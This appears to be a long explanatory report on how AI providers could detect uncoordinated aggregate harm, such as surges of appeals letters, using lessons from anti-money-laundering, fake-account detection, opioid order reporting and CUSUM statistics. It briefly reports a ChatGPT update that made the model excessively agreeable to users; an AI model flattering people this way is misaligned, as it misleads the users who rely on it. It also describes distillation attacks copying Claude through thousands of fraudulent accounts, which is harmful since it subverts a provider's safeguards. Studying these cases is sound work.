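### Adding up cash deposits

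A US bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Someone who wants to avoid a report may make several smaller deposits instead, a crime known as structuring. A related term is smurfing, which the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) defines as breaking up illicit money into amounts small enough to hide among other small transactions. (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, belongs to the world's central banks.)

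Treasury rules handle the simplest cases by adding deposits together. If a bank knows that several cash deposits on the same business day were made by or for the same person, it must treat them as one deposit. Three deposits of $4,000 count as $12,000, so the bank must report them, even though it would not have to report any of them alone.

The rule depends on how amounts are grouped and the period over which they are added up. Banks total each person's deposits for each day. If 1,000 customers each deposit $4,000, the bank takes in $4 million and has nothing to report. People who write to the appeals office are like those 1,000 customers, so a provider has to total requests by recipient instead. It also has to count over more than a day, since an office may take 12 weeks to hire and train staff.

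Enforcement of this rule also shows what can go wrong when officials treat a pattern of amounts as proof of guilt. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which the tax authorities had seized money for suspected structuring, and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine in ten of them. A report only prompts someone to look further, but a seizure can ruin a small business that takes in a lot of cash. Similarly, a high count of appeals letters justifies calling the office but not acting against the people who wrote them.

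### Accounts that act in step

Adding up each person's activity fails when one operator controls thousands of accounts. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used to find such accounts by comparing what they did and when.

SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and an object, such as the Instagram user followed or the internet address used. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct actions, counting each matching pair as one action. Suppose two accounts each follow ten people in a week and eight of the follows match. Their similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. For two ordinary users who also follow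 ten people each but have only one match, it is 1/19, or 0.05.

The system links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Accounts connected by a chain of links form a cluster, even if the accounts at either end have little in common. Facebook's security team kept only clusters of more than 200 accounts, because it had found that almost all accounts in clusters that large were malicious.

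In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than 2 million accounts in total on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that over 99% of the sampled accounts were malicious. Facebook's other methods had missed about 1.9 million of the accounts SynchroTrap found. The inspections could not measure how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

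The method works because ordinary people do different things at different times. Operators usually have a limited number of machines and a deadline to meet, so their accounts act in batches. No single action has to be harmful. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) describes a system that can identify accounts controlled by botnets (networks of hijacked computers) even if those accounts have posted nothing malicious.

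A provider can reduce the number of comparisons it makes by borrowing a shortcut from SynchroTrap, which compared only accounts that acted on the same object. Comparing all of Facebook's 600 million daily users would have meant checking about 180 quadrillion pairs, so Cao and colleagues used this shortcut to make the task manageable. A provider can similarly sort conversations by recipient and compare only those within each group. For example, 960 people who write to the appeals office form only about 460,000 pairs.

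The similarity score, however, is useless for people who act only once. If two strangers each write one letter to the office in the same hour, their only actions match, so their similarity is 1, higher than that of the two accounts that shared eight of their ten follows. If the news reports that many benefits decisions were wrong, hundreds of people may write that evening, and the surge will look perfectly coordinated.

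SynchroTrap avoids this mistake by looking for accounts that keep acting together over a period such as a week. A provider could do the same to separate campaigns from uncoordinated use. If 200 of 980 conversations about appeals came from one operator's accounts, removing those accounts would reduce the total to 780. Other measures would have to deal with any remaining load.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

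AI providers already run this kind of detection against companies that copy their models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often legitimately distill their own models, but a competitor can also use the technique to acquire abilities cheaply.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude in this way. According to the report, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

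One prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many customers might write something similar, but variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Other signs included coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Anthropic then used technical records to trace the accounts to particular companies, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and only it has access to most of the evidence.

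The first step, counting similar requests across accounts, would work equally well for the appeals letters. The second step, tracing the accounts to an operator, would fail because the appellants have no operator.

Anthropic also had a strong reason to look for copying, because copying harms it by helping its competitors. A provider loses nothing when an appeals office falls behind on letters written with its product, and every letter is a sign that the product is useful. A provider therefore needs another reason to look for aggregate harm.

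### Opioid orders that nobody reported

Companies that distributed opioid painkillers to American pharmacies had the same conflict of interest. They earned money from each order, while addiction harmed patients, their families and their towns. A single order came from a licensed pharmacy, was for a legal drug and could look like any other.

A federal regulation from the 1970s requires drug distributors to run a system for detecting suspicious orders and to report these orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Suspicious orders include those that are unusually large or small, deviate substantially from a normal pattern, or come with unusual frequency. In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a federal appeals court confirmed that a distributor must report such an order unless it investigates and dispels the suspicion. Masters's software held unusual orders, but the company failed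 to investigate or report many of them.

A settlement with McKesson, one of the largest distributors, shows how little the duty achieved. The US Department of Justice announced in January 2017 that McKesson's Colorado warehouse had processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances between June 2008 and May 2013. McKesson had reported 16 of them as suspicious, all connected to a single incident. It paid $150 million in the settlement, after paying $13.25 million in 2008 over similar failures.

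A drug distributor sees only its own sales to a pharmacy, but the DEA receives sales records from all distributors and can add them up. In 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported that distributors had together sent 20.8 million opioid pills over roughly a decade to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of about 3,000 people. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the DEA had been slow to respond to growing opioid abuse and had not used its data effectively. Between 2002 and 2013 the agency had allowed manufacturers to increase output of oxycodone, a common opioid, by nearly 400%.

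Better statistics would not have solved this problem, because the distributors had little to gain from reporting a good customer, and for years the penalties were small and came late. In 2021 the three largest distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle thousands of claims, long after most of the pills had been sold.

This suggests that an AI provider should not be the only one to see its counts. If it automatically sends the appeals office a weekly figure, the office can prepare whether or not the provider wants to act. Regulators could also require a provider to state in advance what it will do at a given level of load, so that outsiders can check whether it did. If providers have to report only what they themselves judge suspicious, they may file as few reports as McKesson did.

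The opioid rule's wording would also need to change. A "normal pattern" usually means the customer's own past activity, so the baseline rises along with steady growth. Suppose a provider compares each week's appeals letters with the average of the previous 26 weeks. If the number grows by 2% a week, it is always about 29% above that average, so an alarm set at 50% above the average would never sound, even though the number would nearly triple in a year. Comparing the number of letters with the office's capacity avoids this problem.

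The precedent is closest where nobody in the supply chain was a criminal. Some pharmacies and clinics knowingly supplied addicts, but many pills went to patients whose doctors believed they were helping. In 2022 a federal judge in West Virginia rejected claims by Huntington and Cabell County against three distributors, partly because doctors acting in good faith had written most of the prescriptions. An appeals court overturned that judgment in 2025. The dispute resembles the one about the Harmless Torturers, except that the distributors kept sales records and had a legal duty to watch for unusual orders.

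In 2018, Congress also required the DEA to tell distributors how many of them supply a given pharmacy and how many opioids the pharmacy receives in total, without naming the other suppliers. Distributors can therefore no longer say that they knew only about their own shipments.

### Pooling data between banks

Money launderers move funds through several banks so that no single bank sees the whole route. A payment system carries transfers between banks, so its data show more of the route. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025) reports an experiment with the Bank of England on how much this wider view helps.

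No suitable real data existed, so the researchers simulated a year of payments by 1.8 million account holders at eight banks. They added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, which involved about 1% of the accounts. Each bank knew a lot about its own customers. The payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver. The full results appear in the BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*:

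| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The payment system had a wider view than the banks but less detail, and it did slightly worse. Combining the two raised the share of illicit accounts found from 44% to 49%, which the researchers report as a 12% improvement. The improvement was 26% for new types of scheme. The payment system helped most with schemes that spread across many accounts at different banks.

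How much pooling helped depended on how the banks used the payment system's risk scores. If they relied on those scores alone, they did worse than without them. If they took the higher of their own score and the payment system's for each account, they did somewhat better overall. They did best when they fed the payment system's scores into their own detection software, which learned from past investigations when those scores were reliable. An appeals office should treat a provider's count in the same way. It could compare the provider's figures with the letters it received in past weeks to learn how much notice the figures give.

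All of these models had learned from accounts already labeled illicit or legitimate. The researchers also tested software that looked for unusual accounts without using labels. When each method flagged 1% of accounts in the payment system's data, the unlabeled method found 6% of the illicit accounts and software trained on labels found 39%. Picking accounts at random would have found about 1%. Between 92% and 95% of the accounts the unlabeled method flagged were legitimate, because most unusual behavior has nothing to do with crime.

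Labels helped even with unfamiliar schemes. Software trained on labeled examples of seven types of laundering found 31% of the accounts involved in three types it had never seen, while the method without labels found 5%. But experts designed the simulated schemes, so real criminals may be harder to catch. The simulation also left out business accounts.

Project Aurora, an earlier experiment on simulated data, reported larger gains. Machine learning on pooled data detected two to three times as many money launderers as the fixed rules that single banks often use, with up to 80% fewer false alarms. But this comparison changes both the data and the method. Machine learning at single banks cut false alarms by about 40%, so pooling accounts for only part of the gain. The banks in Project Hertha used machine learning from the start, which probably explains much of the difference between the two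 projects' results.

Aurora also compared pooling data across borders with pooling it within each country. The software found about 75% of launderers with cross-border data and about 60% with national data. In a third test, banks in different countries trained a shared model without exchanging any transactions. That model found slightly under 70% of launderers but cut false alarms by only 40%. For this reason, the BIS Innovation Hub describes a trade-off between keeping data local and detecting more crime.

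### Pooling in Singapore and the Netherlands

In April 2024, Singapore launched COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks can pool information about customers. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*, the banks may share this information only if a customer shows enough warning signs of certain crimes, such as the misuse of companies or of trade finance.

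In its first year, COSMIC led to the closure of more than 1,150 suspicious accounts and the discovery of two suspicious networks, according to *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026). The figures do not show how many of the closed accounts were involved in crime or how many customers lost their accounts wrongly. An international review recommended expanding COSMIC, and Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reported in August that the platform would add more banks and types of crime over two years. According to Fintech News Singapore, the authorities will weigh the expansion against customers' privacy and the risk of "undue de-risking," in which banks drop customers to avoid trouble.

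Five Dutch banks attempted something far broader when they set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to look for patterns that no single bank could spot. Together the banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. A government bill would have let banks pool all their customers' transactions, except payments under €100 by private individuals.

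Then the European Union agreed on its own rules. An annex to a letter from the Dutch finance minister, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, compares them with the bill. The EU rules let more kinds of institution take part, including public bodies, but participants may share data only on customers who have a higher risk of money laundering or whose risk they need more information to judge. In the letter, *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2024), the minister told parliament that the bill's provisions could not stand in their current form once the EU rules applied in 2027.

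*Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reported that the banks decided to wind TMNL down that July because its model was incompatible with the new regulation. *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (The Paypers, 2024) described the same change as an adaptation to a broader legal basis for cooperation.

COSMIC and the EU rules both start from customers who already look risky or might be. A pool of AI providers that did the same would exchange nothing about the appeals letters, because none of the people writing them would qualify. The broader Dutch approach could find patterns among people who look ordinary, but only by collecting data on nearly everyone. Providers can avoid that choice when the use is uncoordinated, because measuring the load on an office takes only a total, whereas banks have to follow money from one account to another.

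### Where the analogy breaks down

All these systems end with a decision about an account, a customer or an order. Facebook asked users of suspicious accounts to prove they were human, and Singapore's banks closed accounts. When users aren't coordinating, there is no culprit, so an AI provider that copied the whole procedure would correctly detect a surge and then act against people who aren't to blame. It can reuse the counting method but has to replace the steps that follow.

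Uncoordinated use also lacks the confirmed past cases that made so much difference in Project Hertha. A bank can mark an account as illicit after an investigation, but nobody can mark one appeals letter as harmful and another as harmless, because the harm comes from their combined volume. Software that looks for unusual activity without labels would find plenty in a provider's traffic, such as changes around exam seasons, holidays and new films, but most of it would not overload anyone.

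A provider could label recipients, instead of requests, by whether they were overloaded. The examples could include the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, the reports sent to curl, the growth of papers based on the NHANES health survey, and services that received more requests and coped. Software could then learn which signs came before an overload. Eighty-four is a small number of cases, but backlogs are recorded, whereas most money laundering is never discovered. BIS Innovation Hub cites an estimate by Europol, the EU's police agency, that authorities recover less than 2% of laundered funds.

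Aggregate harm is easier to detect than fraud in one respect. Fraudsters change their behavior when someone looks for them. Their targets can change too, as when MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model. People who contest a benefits decision have no reason to disguise their requests, and they usually name the office. A method that finds their letters this month will probably still work next month, unless the provider starts to refuse or delay such requests.

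### What AI providers could share

Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. These indicators help them recognize the same operator on another platform, but don't help with uncoordinated use, which has no operator behind it.

The 2018 opioid law offers a better model because it gives each seller the total sold to a pharmacy without identifying the other sellers. AI providers could each send a neutral body the number of conversations about a given office and receive the sum. They would not need to share names, accounts or text. Because the companies are rivals, the arrangement would still raise questions of competition law, so the body should publish only the total.

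Suppose that the 1,200 letters the appeals office receives each week in June come from these sources:

| Source of the letter | Letters a week | Visible to the provider | Visible to a pool of providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's assistant | 700 | Yes | Yes |
| Other companies' assistants | 250 | No | Yes |
| Models on people's own computers | 50 | No | No |
| People writing without AI | 200 | No | No |
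| Total visible | 1,200 | 700 | 950 |

The pool covers 950 letters, which is below the capacity of 1,100. Only the office sees all 1,200. Fraud investigators lack such a complete view because no bank or agency sees every step of a laundering scheme. For an overloaded office, pooling mainly shows where the growth comes from and which companies could help slow it, and it may give a few days' notice.

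Pooling helps more when the harm has no single recipient. Nobody receives all the stock advice that assistants give in one day, or all the draft papers on one health survey before researchers submit them. If three providers each see 40 people testing a different factor for depression, they can learn that there were up to 120 tests only by pooling their counts. Providers would have to report these counts by topic, which requires a shared list of topics.

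Such a list takes work because each provider's software groups conversations differently. One company's "benefits appeals" may include questions about deadlines that another files under legal advice. Project Aurora found that shared definitions and consistent data fields were important for banks, even though their payments already follow common formats. AI providers would have to agree on a fixed question, such as whether the user wants a letter to a named office, and test their models on the same sample conversations.

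Totals can also count the same letter twice. If 100 of the appellants draft their letters with two assistants, the pooled total will be 1,050 instead of 950. Banks can use coded identifiers to match records, but AI providers would have to share data about individual users to do the same. A survey of appellants could estimate the overlap without that data.

### Models on people's own machines

No pool can count the letters that people write with models running on their own computers. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The user's computer processes the requests, so the developer never receives them and may not know that anyone is using the model. The same is true when a company runs such a model on its own servers for its own use. Businesses that run open-weight models for customers do receive requests and could join a pool, but they would have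 to agree to it.

Banks similarly can't see payments made in cash. In Project Hertha, the payment system was much less effective at detecting schemes that used few accounts and combined transfers with cash or other forms of payment. Pooling data from more banks does not help trace money that never passes through a bank.

The gap can also make a trend misleading. If half of the provider's 700 letter writers switch to a model on their own computers, the pool's count falls from 950 to 600. An analyst might conclude that the pressure on the office has dropped by more than a third, although the office still receives 1,200 letters a week. Strict limits on the providers' assistants could cause this kind of switch.

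Only measurements taken where these letters arrive include them. The office can count the letters it receives, and researchers can use word frequencies to estimate how much of the text people wrote with AI, wherever the model ran. Neither method identifies the model, so the office would know the scale of the problem but not whom to ask for help.

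## Telling a real warning from noise

The number of letters to the appeals office changes every week, usually for no important reason. If a provider warned the office after every rise, the staff would soon stop listening, but if it waited until it was certain that a rise mattered, the warning would come too late.

### Setting a baseline

In January, about 500 of the 700 weekly conversations about the appeals office produce a finished letter. Suppose the provider finds that these drafting requests average 500 a week with a standard deviation of 25, so about two weeks in three fall between 475 and 525. If people wrote independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation would be the square root of 500, or about 22. Holidays and news therefore add only a little variation.

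The baseline should come from a fixed period, not a moving average, and account for seasonal changes. If the office mails its yearly decisions in March and requests always reach 560 in April, the provider can divide April's count by 1.12 before comparing it with the baseline of 500. A provider with only one year of data cannot tell a seasonal peak from growth, but it can ask the office when it mails decisions.

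Product launches are harder to allow for. Suppose the provider makes its assistant free and drafting requests jump to 600. Some of the new users would otherwise have used a rival's assistant, so the office receives fewer than 100 extra letters. Dividing the count by the provider's total use could hide this real increase, so it is safer to keep the raw count and ask the office whether its intake has risen.

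The provider can also cause a jump by updating the model that labels conversations. Running the old and new versions on the same few weeks of conversations shows how much of the jump comes from the update.

### The cumulative-sum rule

The simplest alarm goes off when requests in a single week exceed a limit, such as 575, which is three standard deviations above the average. Suppose requests rise to an average of 550 a week and stay there. If letters from all other sources also grow by 10%, the office receives 1,100 letters a week, its full capacity. But only about one week in six would exceed 575. Several weeks in a row near 550 would be strong evidence of a rise, but this alarm depends only on the count for a single week.

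The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from week to week. If x is this week's number of requests, then:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + x − 512.5)

The provider raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 125. In this example, the average rises to 550 in week 4:

| Week | Requests | Difference from 512.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | −22.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 520 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 495 | −17.5 | 0 |
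| 4 | 545 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 5 | 562 | 49.5 | 82 |
| 6 | 538 | 25.5 | 107.5 |
| 7 | 555 | 42.5 | 150 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the fourth week of the rise, although no week reached 575. The sum can also be used to estimate the new level. It grew by 150 in four weeks, or 37.5 a week. Adding 37.5 to 512.5 gives an estimate of 550.

The provider never lets the sum fall below zero, because a quiet year would otherwise build up a large negative total that a real surge would have to cancel before the alarm could sound. It subtracts 512.5 rather than 500, and this extra allowance of 12.5 keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best allowance is half the rise one wants to detect, so 12.5 suits a rise of 25 requests a week.

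SAS, a maker of statistical software, publishes a table of how long such rules take on average to raise an alarm. The table below converts its figures to the appeals office and adds the single-week limit for comparison:

| Alarm rule | Average weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a rise to 525 | Weeks to detect a rise to 550 | Weeks to detect a rise to 575 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum above 100 | 335 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
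| Sum above 125 | 931 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Sum above 150 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Single week above 575 | 741 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

With a limit of 125, the cumulative sum detects a rise to 525 four times as fast as the single-week limit and still gives fewer false alarms. The single-week limit is faster only for large jumps. The online textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that people often use both rules together for this reason. It also describes restarting the sum at half the limit, here 62.5, to watch more closely after fixing a problem. If the rise to 550 returned, this would cut the average time to an alarm from 4.0 weeks to 2.4.

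A correct alarm can still come too late. If requests grow by 2% a week from 500, the cumulative sum typically passes the alarm level of 125 in the sixth week, but the office's total intake exceeds its capacity before the end of the fifth. The cumulative sum shows that growth is real, but the office still needs a warning level based on its capacity.

### The cost of watching many series

For a single office, a limit of 125 gives one false alarm every 931 weeks, or about 18 years. But a provider may watch thousands of offices, websites and journals. If it watches 5,000 of them, it should expect about 5.4 false alarms a week (5,000 / 931).

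That is about 280 false alarms a year. If ten recipients a year become overloaded and the provider detects them all, about one alarm in 29 will be real. An analyst who investigates the first 20 and finds nothing may conclude that the system is broken, although it is working as designed.

Many sources give 465 weeks between false alarms for this rule instead of 931. The lower figure is for a two-sided version, which also raises an alarm when the count falls and so produces twice as many false alarms. A provider worried about overload needs only the one-sided version, so 931 is the correct figure.

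The figure of 5.4 also holds only if every baseline is correct. If the true average is about 506 instead of 500, the SAS table gives one false alarm every 142 weeks. The same relative error in all 5,000 series would produce 35 false alarms a week. An error of this size is quite likely, because an average based on 26 weeks of data is typically off by about five requests.

The usual remedy is to correct for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a given week at 5%, a provider with 5,000 series would allow each one a chance of 0.05 / 5,000, or one in 100,000. The single-week limit would then rise from 575 to about 607, so a lasting increase to 550 would cross it only about one week in 85.

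A stricter standard weakens a cumulative sum much less, because evidence of a lasting rise keeps building up. Raising its limit from 125 to about 167 would cut false alarms across the 5,000 series to about one a week, but detecting a rise to 550 would then take about five weeks instead of four.

Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. At a rate of 20%, about one alarm in five would be false, which may be acceptable if checking each one takes only a phone call. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of methods for watching many series, warns that this can slow detection. Some procedures raise their threshold over time, so they may take a long time to find a change that happens late.

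Watching fewer series also reduces false alarms. If only 300 of the 5,000 recipients are close enough to capacity for a modest rise to hurt them, watching just those would give one false alarm every three weeks.

All these calculations treat the series as independent, but a popular new feature could raise thousands of counts at once and set off hundreds of alarms in the same month. If most of the series grew by about 10%, the analyst should look for a common cause before investigating each recipient.

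### Google Flu Trends

A count can pass every statistical test and still measure the harm poorly. Google Flu Trends used search data to predict the CDC's official figures for the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The CDC's figures usually came out about two weeks late.

Google chose the search terms from 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 past data points. With so many candidates, some will match by coincidence. Searches about high school basketball, for example, tracked the flu closely because both peak in winter. The developers removed such terms by hand, but the system still missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

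Google revised the system, but from August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and more than double the CDC's figures in early 2013. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, an evaluation of the following season, attributes the errors at least partly to changes Google made. In June 2011, for instance, Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever. Both changes could increase flu searches even if no more people were ill.

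An AI provider could make the same mistake. Suppose an update makes the assistant end every conversation about benefits by offering to draft an appeal. Drafting requests rise from 500 to 650 a week, but most of the extra drafts go unsent, so the office receives hardly any more letters. The cumulative sum would raise an alarm within two weeks. The rise in requests would be real, but it would not overload the office.

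The best protection is to keep comparing the count with the office's own intake. During the period when Google Flu Trends ran too high, its average error was 0.49 percentage points. A simple projection from old CDC reports and the time of year had an error of 0.31, and combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. Search data therefore improved the projection from official figures, but were less accurate than that projection when used alone. A provider could likewise combine its latest count with the office's most recent report and update its estimate of how many conversations lead to a letter.

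### Reports from people who bear the harm

Usage logs record what people ask for, but not what happens afterward. Someone who has waited three months for a decision may never have used an AI system, so the delay won't appear in any provider's logs. Only the people waiting and the staff who deal with them can report it.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding patterns in such reports as they arrive. The method tests whether a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population. If a group makes up 10% of the population and β is 2, the method looks for convincing evidence that the group accounts for more than 20% of reports.

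In one version of the test, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that each new report will come from the group. With a medium-sized bet, the gambler's money grows by 40% if the report does and shrinks by 10% if it doesn't. If the group's share is exactly 20%, the gambler breaks even on average (0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1), and the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most one in 290. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the share is higher. If the alarm threshold is $290 for each of 29 groups, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how often someone checks the results. The cumulative-sum rule offers no such guarantee, because it will give a false alarm if it runs long enough.

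The researchers applied three versions of the test to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. Every version flagged men aged 18–29 first, after 34 to 111 reports depending on the version and on β. Reports reached these numbers between February 22 and April 20, 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk. The tests might have shown this sooner, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

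Correcting for the 29 groups delayed the alarms only slightly, but the tests differed in speed. The researchers shuffled the reports into 100 random orders and set β to 2. By the hundredth report, the fastest test had flagged a group in all 100 orders, the betting test in about 80, and the slowest in about 20.

A second experiment used 2019 data on US mortgage applications, in which earlier work had found racial disparities. Dai and colleagues simulated complaints from rejected applicants at three large lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They wanted to find groups whose members were often rejected despite healthy levels of debt. When applicants rejected in this way were the most likely to complain and β was 1.2, the betting test raised an alarm after 638 reports on average. The first groups it flagged had these rejections 70% more often than average.

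When applicants in worse financial health were more likely to report, the tests raised alarms sooner but often flagged less severely harmed groups. In one such case, with β at 1.6, the fastest test took 271 reports on average, but the flagged groups' risk was only 5% above average. A provider that relies on complaints could similarly mistake an office whose clients are unusually quick to complain for one with long delays.

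One could adapt the method to appeals by treating each office as a group. An office that handles 5% of appeals but receives 15% of the complaints about delays would stand out. But the test compares offices with each other, so it would miss a surge that slowed all of them equally. Complaints also arrive only after people have waited, so they are better for confirming a warning than for giving an early one.

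*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting anyone affected by an AI system report problems with it, including people who don't use it. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act when they showed certain patterns. The administrator could be the provider, an organization that uses the system, or an outside body such as a government agency. A provider can act directly but may ignore the results, whereas an outside body has less information but can apply public or legal pressure.

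The proposal cites an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. So many users complained on social media that OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. Such complaints work best for problems that affect many people and make entertaining posts. Delays at a benefits office are familiar and don't make entertaining posts, so its clients need somewhere else to report them.

Reports need to be analyzed together as well as collected. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. Academic researchers have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from the complaint database as a whole. An appeals office could have the same problem if it answered every complaint about delays with an apology without analyzing them together.

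### Estimating the provider's share

Suppose the office confirms that it is overloaded. Before deciding what to do, the provider needs to estimate how many of the letters exist because of its assistant. This step, called attribution, requires a comparison with what would have happened without the assistant.

A staggered launch allows one such comparison. Suppose an assistant becomes available in the north of a country before the south. While only the north has it, letters rise from 1,000 to 1,150 a week there and from 1,000 to 1,050 in the south. If both regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, 50 of the north's 150 extra letters would have come anyway, and the assistant caused the other 100 or so a week. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

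*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studied Change.org, a petition website that fully launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before Australia. Access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words (49%) longer and raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%. It did not change how many people took part or make petitions more likely to attract signatures or comments. If letters to the appeals office changed in the same way, the staff would have more to read even if the number of letters stayed constant.

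The researchers checked that the countries had parallel trends before the launch. They left out 26 weeks of partial testing because they did not know which users had the tool. People in every country could use other AI systems throughout, so the study measures the effect of adding this tool, not of AI writing as a whole.

When a product launches everywhere at once, a provider has to compare the periods before and after the launch instead of comparing places. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, examined Trustpilot reviews of businesses in the seven days before and after OpenAI cut prices or released new models. Other events in those two weeks could also have affected reviews, so they compared unverified reviews with reviews linked to a confirmed purchase or experience, which are harder to fake. After the price cuts and releases, the share of one-star ratings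 among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to the share among verified reviews.

This shows how reviews responded to each improvement in AI, but not how many reviews AI wrote in total. Lerman and colleagues also could not count fake reviews that Trustpilot had already removed. They suspect that businesses used AI to attack competitors, but anything else that affected only unverified reviews in the same weeks would produce the same result.

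Outages allow the opposite comparison. A study of ChatGPT outages by He found that small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower while the service was down. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, outages shorter than half an hour, and outages before 10 a.m. A placebo test, which looks for the same effect where there should be none, found no significant effect. According to Singapore Management University, another study found that total trading volume fell by roughly 10% during outages.

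An outage is less useful for studying appeals than for studying trading, because someone writing a letter can wait until the service returns, while a trader may lose an opportunity within minutes. The weekly total of letters would hardly change even if every letter depended on the assistant.

People are less able to wait out a longer interruption. Italy banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, for about four weeks. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that financial analysts in Italy then issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. But *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall effect on how much code Italian programmers produced, though the effects differed with experience. Users could switch to other tools or disguise their location, so even a ban may understate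 the assistant's effect. *Beyond Code* (2025) covers the eight weeks before the ban, the ban itself and the four weeks after it. If an activity falls when a ban starts and recovers when it ends, the change is less likely to be a coincidence.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is riskier, because the two groups differ in other ways. Someone with a complicated case may be more likely both to use an assistant and to write several letters. The way researchers identify users can also create a false effect. If they count scientists as AI users from the first month in which one of their papers looks AI-written, every user has at least one paper in that month by definition. Output then appears to jump even if AI has no effect.

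*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) avoids this by comparing periods further apart. Scientists who seemed to start using AI in 2023 published 17% to 25% more per month in early 2024 than in early 2022, depending on how strictly the study identified AI use. The same comparison on data from before ChatGPT gave a change between −0.9% and zero. That rules out the false jump, but scientists who were about to become more productive may have been more likely to adopt AI.

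Even with good data, "the provider's share" can mean several things. In June, the provider's users send 700 of the appeals office's 1,200 weekly letters, or 58%, and account for all of the growth since January. But suppose a comparison shows that without the assistant, most of these people would have written by hand or used a rival's product, and the office would still have received 1,080 letters. The assistant then caused only 120 of the letters, or 10%.

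Those 120 letters still push the office over its capacity of 1,100. If another 120 of the letters it receives come from a rival's assistant, removing either company's letters would end the overload, so each company could be held responsible for the whole backlog or could blame the other. The number of extra letters from each provider is more useful for planning a response than its share of the blame, because the load would fall by that number if the provider acted alone.

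### Planting patterns to test the detector

When a detector raises no alarms, the provider needs to know whether nothing is wrong or the detector does not work. It can test the detector by planting artificial patterns in old data. For example, it could choose 200 of its 5,000 series at random, pick a starting week for each and add 10% to every count from then on. An analyst who does not know which series were changed then runs the detector as usual. The provider records how many of the planted rises the detector finds, how long it takes to find them, and how many alarms it raises in the other 4,800 series.

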